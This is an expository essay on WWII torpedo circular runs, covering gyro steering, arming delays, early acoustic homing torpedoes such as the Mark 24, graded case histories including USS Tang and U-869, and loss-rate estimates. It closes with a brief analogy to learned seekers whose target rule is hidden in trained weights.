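# Torpedo safeguards against circular runs, and what they teach about constraining learned autonomous systems

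## How does a torpedo steer, and when does it seek a target by itself?

A torpedo is an explosive charge with its own engine, propellers and rudders, built to run under water and blow a hole in a ship. The English engineer Robert Whitehead invented it in 1866, and Burke (2017) writes in *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare* that torpedoes destroyed almost 50 million tons of shipping in the two world wars. Occasionally a torpedo has kept turning after launch and come back towards the vessel that fired it. This is called a circular run, and navies call the firing vessel "own ship".

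Navies responded with limits separate from the steering, such as a warhead that stays unarmed for the first stretch of the run or a device that stops a torpedo once it has turned too far. Engineers now want similar limits for vehicles whose steering or choice of target is learned from data. Whether the old devices are a good model depends on what each one measured and what its designers could assume about the rest of the torpedo.

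### Keeping a straight course

Some Whitehead torpedoes held their course with fixed vertical vanes, set at an angle the makers found by trial. Others, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *General Description of the Whitehead Torpedo*, had a movable vertical rudder controlled by "Obry gear". This was a gyroscope, a heavy spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing in one direction however the torpedo turns. Rigby's *Obry gyroscope* dates the invention, by the Austrian naval officer Ludwig Obry, to about 1895 and Whitehead's purchase of it to about 1898. Milford's *Torpedoes Through the Thirties* lists five varieties of Whitehead torpedo that the firm E. W. Bliss built for the US Navy, three of them with Obry gyros. The gyro reduced wandering, but it also added an engine to move the rudder, and that engine can steer the torpedo in a circle.

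The U.S. Navy's *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* (1957) explains the steering gear on the Mark 15, a torpedo that destroyers fired from deck tubes. Until firing, a pin holds the gyro wheel's axis parallel to the torpedo's. Compressed air then brings the wheel to full speed in just over half a second, and the pin snaps out so that the wheel can pivot freely in its gimbals (nested, pivoted rings). The torpedo can then turn without turning the wheel.

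A linkage called the pallet mechanism compares the torpedo's heading with the desired course. The propeller shaft moves it back and forth, and on each forward stroke a pair of small pawls passes a cam that marks the desired course. If the torpedo is on course, the pawls straddle the cam and nothing happens. If the torpedo has swung to one side, a pawl strikes the cam, and the next backward stroke shifts the valve of the steering engine, an air-driven piston that turns the rudder to bring the torpedo back. The piston always travels its full distance, so the rudder is hard left or hard right throughout the run, and the torpedo weaves along a very nearly straight track.

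The gyro keeps a torpedo on a set heading but cannot return it to its original line. In American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence*, a submariner recalled a torpedo that jogged left, ran a quarter circle and then straightened out on the proper course. It missed aft of the target because the turn had shifted it off its intended line.

A submarine's tubes are fixed in the hull and the target is seldom straight ahead of them, so crews often need a torpedo to turn after launch. The gyro angle, set before firing, is how far the torpedo turns to reach its final course. Frank Leavitt, the torpedo engineer at E. W. Bliss, worked through an example in his patent *Steering apparatus for automobile torpedoes* (1906, on Google Patents). Suppose the final course lies 100 degrees off the line of the tube. The crew turns a ring in the steering gear 100 degrees the opposite way, so that the gear registers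 a 100-degree error as soon as the gyro starts controlling the rudder. The rudder goes hard over and stays there until the torpedo has turned far enough to line up the ring with the gyro axis. The error is then zero, and the torpedo begins its ordinary straight run.

Leavitt added a cam that increased the rudder's throw during this first arc, from 20 degrees to 40 in the example, so that the torpedo wasted less time and energy on a wide turn. The U.S. Navy warned that torpedoes strayed further from their predicted courses when crews used large gyro angles. A long turn straight after launch was normal, so any device against circular runs had to allow for it.

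### How a straight run becomes a circle

If the rudder stays hard over, the torpedo runs round a circle whose width Leavitt calls the tactical diameter. Let R be the radius of that circle and θ the angle through which the torpedo has turned. Its straight-line distance from the point where the turn began is then

d = 2R sin(θ/2).

The torpedo's distance from the point where it began turning grows to the full diameter of the circle at half a turn, then shrinks to zero at 360 degrees. The firing vessel will have moved by then, so the torpedo may pass clear of it, but a miss isn't guaranteed.

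A jammed rudder is the simplest cause of a circular run. The gyro may be working perfectly and the pallet mechanism may be transmitting a correction on every stroke, but the rudder can't move to apply it.

A failed gyro does the same damage less obviously. The Navy's textbook does not discuss this failure, but the design implies that a torpedo without steering corrections would turn rather than run straight. Its rudder has no middle resting position, so when corrections stop, it stays hard over on the side it last moved to. If the gyro's pin fails to withdraw, the wheel turns with the torpedo, and the steering gear does not register any turn. If the crew had set a gyro angle of 100 degrees, the gear would register 100 degrees of error indefinitely, and the torpedo would circle until its air ran out. If the gyro is missing, or its wheel never gets up to speed, nothing holds the reference direction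 still, and corrections stop or come at random.

Circular runs were uncommon. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* attributes them, and several other wartime malfunctions, mostly to poor preparation or faulty adjustment by crews. That explanation is plausible but hard to check. USS Tang's last torpedo circled back and sank the submarine. Before that attack, the crew had inspected the gyros and watched the steering gear move freely, though they could have missed a fault. The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)* gives no mechanical cause.

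### Depth, and the exploder

A torpedo uses two sensors to hold its set depth. A flexible diaphragm, with the sea on one side and a spring on the other, measures water pressure, and a pendulum measures how far the torpedo is tilted up or down. Suppose the Mark 15 is running level but too deep. Pressure pushes the diaphragm in, and the linkage applies up rudder. As the nose rises, the pendulum swings aft and reduces the up rudder. As the torpedo nears its set depth, the pressure falls, the pendulum's effect outweighs the diaphragm's, and the torpedo levels out. With the diaphragm alone, the torpedo would still be climbing steeply when it reached its set depth, and it would overshoot. The depth engine, unlike the steering engine, can hold its rudders at any position between the extremes.

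The exploder sets off the warhead. The U.S. Navy describes the Mark 6 exploder used on the same torpedo, which has a ball resting in a cup. When the torpedo hits something, even at a glancing angle, the ball's inertia carries it forward against a spring and closes an electrical contact. A charged condenser then fires a small detonator, which sets off a booster and then the warhead.

Two safeguards keep the warhead from exploding at the start of the run. The detonator sits inside a thick-walled safety chamber, where it could go off without igniting the booster, and a contact on a small wheel short-circuits the generator that charges the condenser. As the torpedo moves, a water-driven impeller screws the detonator up out of its chamber and turns the wheel until the short circuit opens. This takes the first few hundred feet.

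This is an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action until some measured condition holds, whatever the rest of the machine is doing. An arming delay is an interlock that keeps the warhead from exploding until the weapon has run a set distance or time. The same torpedo has another interlock on its engine, which starts only if a latch in the tube trips a lever and the torpedo's acceleration moves a weight. Neither interlock uses the gyro. Water flowing past the impeller turns it on any heading, and once the exploder has armed, it will fire against any solid object.

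### Homing in the Mark 24

The torpedoes described so far do not respond to the target after launch. A homing torpedo adds a seeker, which senses a target and steers towards it. The first homing torpedo in US service was the Mark 24, which had the cover name "mine" and the nickname FIDO. It was seven feet long, carried 92 pounds of explosive, and was dropped by aircraft near submerged submarines. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* dates the start of the project to December 1941 and the first sinking to 14 May 1943, and credits the weapon with sinking 37 submarines.

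The Mark 24 was passive: it sent out no sound of its own and responded to noise from the target, mainly the noise of bubbles forming and collapsing around a ship's screws. In the version from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the steering worked like this:

1. Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around the middle of the body, at the left, right, top and bottom.
2. The body blocked sound. With a submarine off to the right, the left hydrophone lay in an acoustic shadow and gave the weaker signal.
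3. A circuit amplified the left and right signals, converted each into a voltage that stood for loudness, and subtracted one from the other.
4. The difference worked a relay, and the relay ran a motor that turned the rudder towards the louder side. A sensor on the rudder fed back a voltage that grew with the rudder's angle, and the motor stopped when the two voltages cancelled.
5. The top and bottom hydrophones did the same for up and down, with further voltages from a depth gauge and a pendulum.

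The rudder angle to the right was k(S_R − S_L), where S_R and S_L are the loudness on the right and left and k is a constant of the circuit, so the rudder stayed centered when both sides were equally loud. Researchers at Harvard, who were developing a rival version, found that the old hard-over steering would have performed equally well.

The rule worked only if the two channels matched. If one amplifier boosted its signal slightly more than the other, equal sounds would appear unequal and the torpedo would steer to one side. Early systems avoided this problem by switching a single amplifier back and forth between the two hydrophones.

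The Mark 24 ran at a fixed depth until its seeker picked up a strong enough sound, and then steered by that sound. In the Mark 28, which submarines used against surface ships, the gyro and the seeker competed for control of the rudder. The experimental Mark 22 used active homing, sending out pulses and steering by their echoes. It worked out the direction of an echo and changed its own gyro angle to match, a setting that crews had previously made themselves. By 1957, the U.S. Navy was describing some homing torpedoes that switched between a gyro course, a search pattern and homing as the situation required.

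The Mark 24 steered "toward the loudest noise" (WW2DB, *Mark 24 file photo*). The noise had to be strong enough to trigger the circuit, and deep enough, because a depth ceiling cut the seeker off near the surface. Loudness was measured at the torpedo, so it could steer toward a quiet ship nearby instead of a noisy one far away.

The circuit could not distinguish a friend from an enemy. Its inputs were four loudness readings, the torpedo's depth and tilt, and the position of its rudders. The propellers of a British destroyer and a U-boat both make bubbles, and subtracting one loudness from another discards whatever else the sound might have revealed. German acoustic torpedoes had the same limitation, which Allied escorts exploited by towing noisemakers louder than their own propellers.

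The Mark 24 homing torpedo posed no danger to the aircraft that dropped it. Submarines and surface ships face a greater risk from their own homing torpedoes, because the launching vessel is likely to be the nearest source of noise in the first seconds after launch. A homing torpedo can therefore come back even when every part is working, whereas a straight-running torpedo comes back only if something breaks. For this reason, the Naval Submarine League treats protection of the launching vessel and other friendly vessels as the major new safety requirement of these weapons. Designers met it by adding safeguards around the seeker, such as depth limits and a straight first leg, without changing the rule the torpedo follows to pursue a target.

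### A goal without an enemy

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that a machine can have a goal in more than a figurative sense. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device that predicted the paths of enemy aircraft. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock is not purposeful, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. Neither is a gun, because it can be fired at random and the goal belongs to whoever aims it. But some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", such as "a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism". The paper calls these servomechanisms, or, more plainly, goal-seeking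 machines.

These machines work by negative feedback, which means they act to reduce the error, their remaining distance from the goal. The old straight-runner is an in-between case. Its gyro gives it feedback about its heading, but it gets none from the ship it is meant to hit, and the crew supplied all the information about the target before firing. The Mark 24 gets feedback from the target's noise.

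Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish pursuit that predicts from pursuit that does not. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba "merely follows the source to which it reacts". The Mark 24 pursued its target as the amoeba does. Its error was zero when the sound was equally loud on its left and right and on its top and bottom, which happened when its nose pointed at the source. Its only goal was to bring that error to zero, and the goal of sinking the U-boat belonged to the people who dropped it.

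Those people could at least read the machine's goal from its circuit diagram. For any pair of signals, an engineer could work out which way the rudder would go and see that the ship's identity did not affect the result. The rule was fixed, and its designers knew its defects. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data or reward, rather than from rules its designers wrote. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected the learning and memory of any robot an engineer might build in 1943 to be "quite rudimentary".

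If a neural network trained on recordings of ships labelled friendly or hostile replaced the Mark 24's subtraction circuit, the torpedo might leave a friendly destroyer alone, which the original could not do. The impeller on the exploder would turn as before, but the rule for pursuit would now lie in thousands of weights that nobody chose one by one. The network might have learned a real difference between propellers, or, if all the hostile recordings came from colder water, it might have learned to detect that instead. Networks using either rule could score equally well on the recordings, and no wiring diagram would show which one was in the torpedo. The Mark 24's designers knew that their seeker would chase any ship and could plan for it, whereas the designers of this one would have to estimate what it chases from tests on the sounds they had thought to play to it.

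## Which vessels were hit or threatened by their own torpedoes, and how good is the evidence?

Most evidence about circular runs comes from people aboard the firing vessel, and a torpedo that comes back tends to kill them, so the evidence varies greatly in quality. Men on USS Tang's bridge watched the torpedo turn, while the only survivor of USS Tullibee knew there had been an explosion but not what caused it. For some German submarines, the evidence is little more than that the boat went missing and carried a type of torpedo with a bad reputation.

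The table uses three grades. A case is established if witnesses saw the torpedo malfunction or the crew survived to explain what had happened. It is probable if testimony is consistent with a returning torpedo but incomplete. It is conjectural if someone has inferred the torpedo from a disappearance or a wreck.

| Vessel | Outcome | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Tang | Sank | Men on the bridge watched half the turn | Established |
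| HMS Trinidad | Damaged, 32 dead | Ship and most of the crew survived | Established |
| USS Sargo | Near miss | Crew survived and found the cause | Established |
| USS Tullibee | Sank | One survivor, who felt the explosion | Probable |
| U-862 | Near miss | Crew's own account | Probable |
| HMS Biter | Chased | Brief later mention | Probable |
| USS Growler | Sank | Reports from two nearby submarines | Conjectural |
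| USS Grunion | Sank | Wreck and reconstruction | Conjectural |
| U-972 and U-377 | Missing | Elimination of other causes | Conjectural |
| U-869 | Sank | Wreck; a rival explanation is stronger | Conjectural |

### USS Tang

On the night of 24 October 1944, Tang had two torpedoes left after attacking a Japanese convoy in the Taiwan Strait. The crew spent about an hour checking both, then went back to finish off a crippled transport. According to the U.S. Navy, the captain, Richard O'Kane, lined up the submarine so that the torpedoes needed a gyro angle of zero, meaning no turn after launch. The circular run that followed therefore cannot have been a planned turn that failed to stop.

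The first of the two ran true. The second curved sharply left as soon as it left the tube, broke the surface early in its turn, then leapt in and out of the water. It was an electric Mark 18, which leaves no trail of exhaust bubbles, but the sea was phosphorescent that night, so the men on the bridge could follow its wake through 180 degrees. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear. The torpedo hit the port side near the stern about 20 seconds after firing, by which time its exploder had armed.

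Of the nine survivors, three had been on the bridge, one escaped from the flooded conning tower, and five got out through an escape trunk in the bow. O'Kane wrote his account from memory about a year later, after his release from a Japanese prison camp. He had been washed off the bridge as the submarine sank, so he pieced together events inside the hull from what the other eight told him.

An account made this way leaves some details unsettled. The Navy's investigators could not tell which of two neighbouring compartments the torpedo had struck. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, dates the sinking to 25 October and counts four survivors from the men topside, while the Navy's damage report counts three. None of this affects the main finding. A left turn is consistent with a hit on the port side. The timing also fits, because a Mark 18 at its rated 29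 knots covers about 330 yards in 20 seconds, enough for one circle roughly 100 yards across.

The loss also shows why a torpedo shouldn't be judged by the ones fired before it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang SS 306* credits the submarine with 22 hits from 24 torpedoes on that patrol. Of the other two, one missed and one sank Tang.

### USS Tullibee

Tullibee was lost earlier, and the evidence that its own torpedo hit it is much thinner. On the night of 26 March 1944, north of the Palau Islands, the submarine came within about 3,000 yards of a Japanese transport and fired two torpedoes from its bow tubes. A minute or two later, a violent explosion shook the boat and it sank. Clifford Kuykendall, a gunner's mate on the bridge, was knocked unconscious and came to in the water. He heard voices for about ten minutes, and then they stopped. A Japanese destroyer picked him up the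 next day, and he survived the war as a prisoner.

Kuykendall, Tullibee's survivor, could report the firing, the explosion and the interval between them, but he did not see a torpedo coming back. In its *Tabular Summary of U.S. Submarine Losses During World War II*, the Bureau of Ships, the Navy office responsible for ship design, graded the cause as "certain", its highest grade. Yet beside the grade, the Bureau conceded that "there is no conclusive evidence" and called a circular run "quite likely". The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the Bureau defined "certain" to mean that a conclusion rested on survivors' reports, such as Kuykendall's.

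Later writers dropped the doubt, though nobody seems to have found new evidence in the meantime. The main text of the Bureau of Ships' *Submarine Report* (1949) counts, without reservation, two submarines sunk by their own malfunctioning torpedoes. Almost seventy years later, Cox wrote that one of Tullibee's torpedoes "circled back and hit and sank the submarine".

Tullibee may have fired either the electric Mark 18 or the faster, steam-driven Mark 14. In the interval of one to two minutes before the hit, a Mark 18 would have run roughly 1,000 to 2,000 yards, and a Mark 14 at 46 knots about 50% farther. Either distance is several times what Tang's torpedo ran before it hit, so Tullibee's torpedo must have made a much wider circle or circled more than once. Both are possible, since a rudder can stick at a small angle and a submarine can move out of the way of the first pass.

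"Probable" seems the right grade for this loss, at the upper end. A returning torpedo would produce a single large explosion so soon after firing, and no known Japanese attack matches the loss. A hit from a Japanese weapon would also fit the timing, however, because the convoy had a destroyer and two other escorts.

### Trinidad and Sargo

The British cruiser HMS Trinidad offers the best evidence from a surface ship, because most of the people aboard survived. On 29 March 1942, Trinidad was escorting a convoy to northern Russia when it met German destroyers in the Barents Sea. It fired a torpedo at the badly damaged Z26, but the torpedo turned round and hit the cruiser, killing 32 men. The ship reached Russia, where workers patched the hull. German aircraft bombed it on the way home in May, and the British scuttled it.

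The usual explanation is that Arctic cold had stiffened the oil in the torpedo's gyro or steering gear. This is plausible, since ice had also kept other torpedoes from leaving their tubes during the same attack. It remains an inference because the explosion destroyed the part that could have confirmed it.

The submarine USS Sargo was almost hit by its own torpedo, which is known to have circled back because the crew had never installed the gyro.

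Sargo had another incident involving a gyro error. The submarine's captain had complained about torpedoes that failed against easy targets, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, sent an expert. While preparing a trial torpedo, the expert set its gyro backwards, and Sargo's torpedo officer caught the mistake. The expert then found nothing wrong with the crew's maintenance or procedures, but blamed the crew in his report anyway. Although Sargo's crew did leave out a gyro, the general claim that careless crews caused circular runs calls for some caution, because the people assigning blame also had designs to defend.

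A second defect may have saved one submarine from its own torpedo. A submariner wrote in American Heritage that one of his boat's torpedoes exploded close by. He first thought it was only about twenty feet away, but later reasoned that 800 pounds of explosive at that distance would have destroyed the submarine, so it must have exploded farther out. The torpedo had a magnetic exploder, meant to fire when it detected the magnetic field of a steel hull above it. He concluded that this one had fired at the edge of his submarine's field, too far away to do damage. The same fault would explain why two apparent hits on a tanker had not sunk it.

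His reasoning is plausible, though he worked it out afterwards and could not measure the distance. He also mentioned similar reports from other submarines, a second incident of his own, and "innumerable stories of unreported incidents" from friends.

### Growler and Grunion

USS Growler disappeared on 8 November 1944 while attacking a convoy off Mindoro in the Philippines. Two other American submarines, Hake and Hardhead, were working with it. Based on their reports, the Bureau of Ships thought that either Japanese depth charges or one of Growler's own torpedoes might have sunk it, but had no conclusive evidence for either. The Bureau nevertheless recorded the cause as "depth charge" and graded the entry "probable", although no Japanese account was available to support that choice. A reader who saw only the cause and the grade would not know that the Bureau had also considered a circular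 run.

USS Grunion last reported on 30 July 1942 off Kiska, in the Aleutian Islands. It had orders to return to Dutch Harbor but never arrived, and the Bureau listed the cause of its loss as unknown.

The circular-run hypothesis came much later, after a search organised by the captain's sons found the wreck in deep water off Kiska. Peter Stevens set it out in *Fatal Dive* (2012). In this reconstruction, a Mark 14 torpedo circled back and struck the structure around the periscopes without exploding. The blow jammed the diving controls in the full dive position, and the submarine descended below the depth its hull could withstand.

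Every step in that chain could have happened. Some Mark 14 torpedoes did run in circles, and the Mark 14's contact exploder often failed in 1942. But the hypothesis requires a circular run, a dud and a particular kind of jam in sequence, and nobody survived to confirm any of them. Other causes, including gunfire or the sinking itself, could also explain the damaged upper works and jammed controls. Some popular lists of lost submarines now give the circular run as fact, although the evidence from a wreck at that depth can't establish it.

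### Homing torpedoes

Investigators can learn little from a wreck about why a homing torpedo came back, because a torpedo with a jammed rudder does much the same damage as one that worked properly but homed on the wrong ship.

The Naval Submarine League records that a Mark 24 homing torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier, and that the incident gave rise to a joke, "BITER bitten by FIDO". The torpedo threatened a friendly ship rather than the aircraft that dropped it. The League does not give the date, the range or the aircraft involved, though the joke suggests that the ship escaped serious harm.

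The German cases involve the T5, an acoustic torpedo that U-boats fired mainly at escort ships. In 1944 U-862 fired one that turned back towards it, and the submarine escaped by crash-diving, as German orders required after firing a T5. U-862 survived to the end of the war, so its crew could report the incident, but there was no outside witness, and the crew could follow the torpedo only by its sound during the dive.

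U-972 and U-377 vanished in the North Atlantic in the winter of 1943–44 with everyone aboard. Some historians suspect that their own T5 torpedoes sank them, because the boats carried T5s, T5s could turn back, and no Allied attack seemed to account for the losses. This reasoning by elimination works only if the list of Allied attacks is complete and their recorded results are correct, and the case of U-869 shows that such a list can be badly wrong.

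U-869 also sank with everyone aboard, in early 1945. For decades the sinking was officially credited to an American and a French warship that had attacked a contact off Morocco on 28 February. In 1991 sport divers found an unknown U-boat about 230 feet down off New Jersey. Six years later one of them, John Chatterton, brought up a box of spare parts with a tag that read U-869, which showed that the official credit was wrong.

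Robert Kurson's *Shadow Divers* (2004) made the circular-run theory famous. The divers had found U-869's hull blown open at the control room, apparently from outside. They knew of no successful Allied attack at that spot, and the submarine carried T5s. A torpedo that had missed its target and come back would explain both the hole and the lack of any successful attack in the Allied files.

The later explanation is that two American destroyer escorts, USS Howard D. Crow and USS Koiner, sank U-869 when they attacked a sonar contact in the area on 11 February 1945. They used depth charges and Hedgehogs, which are small bombs thrown ahead of a ship that explode only when they hit something. The crews decided at the time that the contact was an old wreck, so nobody credited them with sinking a submarine. Gary Gentile, a diver and wreck historian, argued in *Shadow Divers Exposed* (2006) that the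 contact was U-869. Reference lists of U-boat losses now generally credit the two ships.

The evidence that the escorts sank U-869 is stronger than the evidence that its own torpedo did. Two ships' logs record the escorts' attack, with its date and position. The wreck also has two separate areas of blast damage, which a series of explosions explains more easily than a single torpedo does. The dispute continues because the crews originally judged that the contact was already a wreck. If they were right, it may have been U-869, sunk earlier by something else, and the attack would explain some of the damage but not the loss. No evidence points to an earlier sinking, but the logs alone can't exclude one.

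So no one has established that a homing torpedo ever sank the vessel that fired it. For American submarines, this is weak evidence of safety because they fired so few. The Naval Submarine League counts 106 wartime shots with the Mark 27, a submarine version of the Mark 24, and 14 with the Mark 28. Zero losses in 120 shots is statistically compatible with a true loss rate as high as one in 40, far worse than any known rate for straight-running torpedoes.

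(USS Scorpion, a nuclear submarine lost in 1968, also has a torpedo theory, but that theory depends on how a torpedo disarms itself after turning.)

### How often did it happen?

Many popular accounts give a figure of about thirty circular runs by American submarine torpedoes. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019) puts it at "at least thirty documented cases", two of them fatal. The origin of the number is unclear, and the article is not a careful source. It dates Tullibee's sinking to 29 July 1944, the day the Navy struck the submarine's name from its register, four months after the loss. It also gives Tang a career of two months, although Tang's first and last patrols were nine months apart.

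Anthony Newpower's *Iron Men and Tin Fish* (2006), a history of the Navy's torpedo troubles, gives a lower count, 24. Newpower did not pursue the subject, because no particular defect clearly explained the runs. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the true number of reported cases is in the twenties or thirties, though both may come from the same list.

The number of torpedoes American submarines fired in the war is usually put at about 14,700. As a rough check, the Bureau of Ships counts 1,682 patrols, which gives nearly nine torpedoes per patrol. That is reasonable for submarines that typically carried 24 and often came home with some unfired.

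The rates are then:

- 30 circular runs in 14,700 shots is 0.20 percent, or about one in 490.
- 24 circular runs is 0.16 percent, or about one in 610.
- Two sinkings is about one for every 7,350 torpedoes, or one for every 841 patrols.

By comparison, the Bureau of Ordnance thought that 2 percent of torpedoes exploded too early, and submarine captains thought it was closer to 10 percent. Circular runs were at least ten times rarer than these premature explosions. But at a rate of one in 490, a submarine that fired all 24 of its torpedoes on a patrol had nearly a 5 percent chance of at least one circular run, if the failures were independent. They may not have been, since a badly trained torpedo crew or a poor batch of gyros would produce several.

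Circular runs were almost certainly underreported. A run could be reported only if someone noticed it, and a submerged crew had only a periscope and hydrophones to detect it. Even on the surface, Tang's crew could follow an electric torpedo in the dark only because the water glowed. A crew would often have logged an ordinary miss when a torpedo circled once, hit nothing and ran down its battery. The unreported incidents described in American Heritage also suggest an undercount.

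The Navy's damage statistics do not fill the gap. The Bureau of Ships' *Briefs of War Damage Incurred by U.S. Submarine During World War II* describes 110 cases in which submarines survived damage and attributes one, that of USS Flying Fish on 24 May 1944, to the submarine's own torpedo. A Mark 18 exploded close behind Flying Fish as it withdrew from an attack, and the shock knocked out much of its electrical power. The Bureau called this a probable premature explosion and did not mention a circular run. Another submarine, USS Sand Lance, had to fire a torpedo that had started running inside its tube, and the warhead exploded about twenty seconds later. The Bureau listed that case under bombs and depth charges, which had caused the main damage.

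None of the 110 cases is a known circular run. The warhead held several hundred pounds of explosive, so a torpedo that circled back usually either missed, leaving no damage to report, or sank the submarine.

Better numbers would have to come from the patrol reports. The wartime submarine command and its analysts compiled detailed statistics on attacks, but the Naval Submarine League describes the printed version as too long to analyze easily by hand.

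### The submarines that never reported

The two known sinkings are subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that were recorded. If a submarine's own torpedo kills everyone aboard, the submarine fails to return and nobody reports a circular run.

Most American submarines lost in World War II left no survivors to report the cause. The Naval History and Heritage Command names only a handful with crew members who returned from Japanese captivity. The Bureau of Ships could not definitely establish the fate of 36 of the 52 submarines lost. It assigned probable or possible causes to 30 and listed the other six as unknown.

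The method behind those assignments makes circular runs harder to find. Investigators had a Japanese list of 468 attacks classed as "positive" sinkings of submarines, about nine times the number of American submarines lost from all causes. If just one attack on the list could be matched to a missing submarine, and nothing better was available, the Bureau of Ships recorded that attack as the probable cause. With so many false claims on the list, some matches must be coincidences.

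A submarine sunk by its own torpedo is especially likely to be wrongly matched to an enemy attack, because it was probably attacking an escorted convoy at the time. For hours after Tang's own torpedo sank it, Japanese vessels dropped depth charges near the wreck. If all nine survivors had drowned, investigators would have known only that Tang disappeared near an escorted convoy, and perhaps that the Japanese claimed to have sunk a submarine there. It would then have been reasonable, but wrong, to list the cause as "Depth charge, probable."

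Survivors' reports explain eight of the American submarines lost on war patrols to enemy action or their own weapons: two were lost to depth charges, two to mines, one to bombing, one to gunfire, and two, Tang and Tullibee, to their own torpedoes. If circular runs caused the same share of the 36 unexplained losses, a quarter, that would add nine, but this extrapolation is speculative.

But those eight are a poor sample. Tullibee and Tang were both attacking on the surface at night, so they had men on the bridge who had a chance of being thrown clear when the torpedo hit. Tullibee's only survivor and three of Tang's nine were among them. A submarine sunk by depth charges at 300 feet usually leaves no survivors. Circular runs against surfaced submarines are therefore probably over-represented among losses with witnesses, and the estimate of nine is likely too high.

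Another estimate assumes that the ten losses with the least evidence were all circular runs. Six are the unknowns, and the Bureau attributed the other four to mines only because there were minefields in the patrol area and no Japanese attack fitted. The assumption is extreme, since one of the ten, USS Dorado, disappeared on its way to the Panama Canal and may have been bombed by an American aircraft. The total number of circular runs would rise from 30 to 40, and the rate from one in 490 to about one in 370. The share that sank the submarine would change far more, from two in 30 (about 7 percent) to 12 in 40 (30 percent).

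## Why did the arming delay not save USS Tang?

The arming delay on Tang's last torpedo worked. By the figures in the U.S. Navy's damage report, the warhead should have armed about eight seconds before it hit the submarine. The delay depended on how far the torpedo had run through the water, but the crew's safety depended on how far the torpedo was from the submarine. These distances are nearly the same on a straight run, but when a torpedo circles, it comes back towards the submarine while the distance it has run keeps growing.

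### What the impeller measures

An impeller and gear train armed the Mark 8 exploder in Tang's torpedo, much as they did the Mark 6. An impeller turns roughly the same amount per yard of water at any speed, so the mechanism effectively measures distance. A torpedo at half speed would take twice as long to arm but would do so at the same point on its track.

This kind of arming works in only one direction. According to the U.S. Navy's 1957 textbook, the wheel that removes the short circuit in the Mark 6 has a stretch of rim without teeth. When that stretch reaches the drive gear, the wheel stops permanently. If the torpedo later turns around, water still flows past the impeller from front to back, and nothing returns to its safe position.

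According to the same Navy textbook, an exploder should "remain inoperable while the torpedo is close to the firing ship". But no part of the exploder senses the ship. The designers relied on the torpedo running straight, so that the distance it had run would be about the same as its distance from the ship. If the steering failed, the exploder would still work but would not protect the ship.

### Tang's torpedo, second by second

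At its rated 29 knots, a Mark 18 covers about 16.3 yards a second. The Navy's report puts arming at about 200 yards, or 12 seconds, and the hit at about 20 seconds, by which time the torpedo had run some 326 yards. If those 326 yards made one full circle, its radius R was

R = 326 / 2π ≈ 52 yards.

After a run of s yards, the torpedo had turned through s/R radians, so the earlier formula for its distance from the starting point becomes

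d = 2R sin(s/2R).

| Time after firing | Distance run | Angle turned | Distance from launch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 82 yards | 90° | 73 yards |
| 10 seconds | 163 yards | 180° | 104 yards |
| 12 seconds (arms) | 200 yards | 221° | 97 yards |
| 15 seconds | 245 yards | 270° | 73 yards |
| 20 seconds (hits) | 326 yards | 360° | 0 yards |

So the torpedo was never much more than 100 yards from Tang, about the length of the submarine's hull. It also armed after passing the farthest point of its circle.

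The circle is an estimate, because the men on the bridge saw only 180 degrees of the turn and the time of 20 seconds is approximate. The submarine was moving too, but its movement fits the estimate fairly well. The torpedo left a tube in the bow and hit near the stern of a hull 104 yards long. At six knots, Tang would have moved about 67 yards ahead in 20 seconds, and probably somewhat farther because emergency speed had been ordered. That would have brought the stern within a few tens of yards of where the bow had been at launch. A torpedo on a nearly complete left-hand circle would have hit it there, on the port side. If the turn was 330 degrees instead of 360, the radius is 57 yards, which changes little.

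The 200-yard figure is less certain for this run than for an ordinary one, because the torpedo kept leaping out of the water, and no water turned the impeller while it was in the air. But the torpedo would have reached Tang unarmed only if it had spent more than a third of its run in the air, and it plainly did arm.

### Would a longer delay have helped?

The Mark 14, the main American submarine torpedo of the war, used the Mark 6 exploder. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's official wartime history, puts the exploder's arming distance at 450 yards. (The Navy's textbook gives only "the first few hundred feet," so either a later version armed sooner or the phrase is imprecise.) A torpedo with a 450-yard delay on the same 326-yard circle would still have been unarmed when it struck Tang.

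But this would have depended on the size of the circle. For a stationary ship, a torpedo returns unarmed from its first lap only if the circumference is shorter than the arming distance. A 200-yard delay is enough for circles up to 64 yards across, and a 450-yard delay for circles up to 143 yards across. On a wider circle, or on a second lap, the torpedo comes back armed. If Tullibee's own torpedo sank it, that torpedo had run about 1,000 yards or more, which is farther than any arming distance the Navy used or considered.

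The Bureau did propose lengthening the Mark 6's arming delay from 450 yards to 700, but to prevent premature explosions. The exploder's magnetic feature responded to changes in the surrounding field, and a torpedo still turning onto its course or settling to its depth could cause such a change. If the exploder armed during that time, the warhead might go off at once. The 450-yard delay was meant to give the torpedo time to settle as well as to protect the submarine, but the Bureau's experiments suggested that the torpedo needed longer to settle.

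Commanders in the Pacific did not accept the proposal. Submariners already thought the arming distance was too long, and their admirals wanted a simpler exploder. In July 1943 Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature, and the premature explosions stopped. That removed the Bureau's reason for wanting 700 yards. The Mark 8 exploder in Tang's torpedo fired on impact, which may be why its designers could accept a delay of only 200 yards.

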